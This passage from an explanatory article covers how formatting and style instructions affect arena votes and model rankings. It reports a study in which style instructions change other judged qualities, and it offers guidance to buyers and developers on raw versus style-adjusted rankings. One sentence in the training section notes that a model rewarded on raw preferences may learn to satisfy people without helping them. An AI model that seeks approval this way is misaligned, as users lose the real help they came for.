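The French votes suggest that the association between formatting and winning also varies by subject, as it did by type of task for code blocks. With only formatting in the regression, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold type was associated with 64% higher odds of winning in conversations about politics and 15% higher odds in those about education. The association was positive in all 14 subjects, though the estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise. For translation requests, the estimate was negative but compatible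 with no effect.

### Changing one style changes others

If a model's style is easy to change, its default style shouldn't count for much, because users can ask for the style they want. This supports adjusting the votes for style, but it assumes that an instruction about style doesn't change anything else about the answer.

Cho, Yuan and colleagues tested that assumption in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026). They collected 12 common style instructions from research papers, such as "concise", "friendly" and "expert", and gave them one at a time to three language models. Another model, Qwen3-8B, compared each answer with one written without a style instruction and decided which showed more of a given quality.

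Answers from models told to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Telling models to be efficient also shortened their answers, but those answers won more often, with 37.8% on expertise and 33.8% on helpfulness.

Asking for both conciseness and expertise didn't solve the problem. When Llama 3 was told only to be concise, it won 81% of comparisons on conciseness and 28% on how expert it seemed. When it was told to be both, it won 71% on expertise, but its win rate on conciseness fell to 48%.

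Length probably doesn't fully explain the side effects. In a later version of the study, Cho and colleagues gave all answers the same target length and still found them. For example, telling Gemma 4 31B to be friendly in everyday conversation reduced its win rate on professionalism to 16%.

All these verdicts came from judge models, which may associate expertise with long or formal answers more than people do. The concise answers may also have left out useful information, in which case they deserved to be marked down. Either way, a buyer can't assume that a model will keep its other qualities when told to change its style.

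### Choosing, training and measuring

A buyer who plans to use a model without changing its style, and whose readers are much like an arena's voters, has good reason to start with the raw ranking, because those readers will see the formatting along with the content. A company that plans to impose its own style, or to feed the answers into another program, should give more weight to the adjusted ranking and test the leading candidates with its own style instructions. If a model's two ranks are far apart, the buyer should read some of its answers before relying on either rank.

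A developer who takes the raw view when training a model rewards whatever people choose, so the model may learn to satisfy people without helping them, as the embassy experiment suggests can happen. If the developer removes all credit for presentation, the model may stop using headings and lists that readers need. Tracking both scores helps show what has changed. If a new version gains 30 points in the raw ranking and none in the adjusted one, the gain is associated with the measured features, and the developer can test whether readers do any better with the new answers.

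Neither ranking is a good measure of capability in mathematics, science or programming, where tests with known answers are more direct. Adjusting the votes hasn't clearly improved their agreement with such tests. But explaining things well is also a capability, and those tests mostly don't measure it. Researchers could measure it by testing how well readers understand the explanations. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or AI-simplified versions, then asked them multiple-choice questions about the content. Researchers could use the same design to compare two models' explanations, or one explanation with and without its formatting, and give credit for presentation only where readers understood more.
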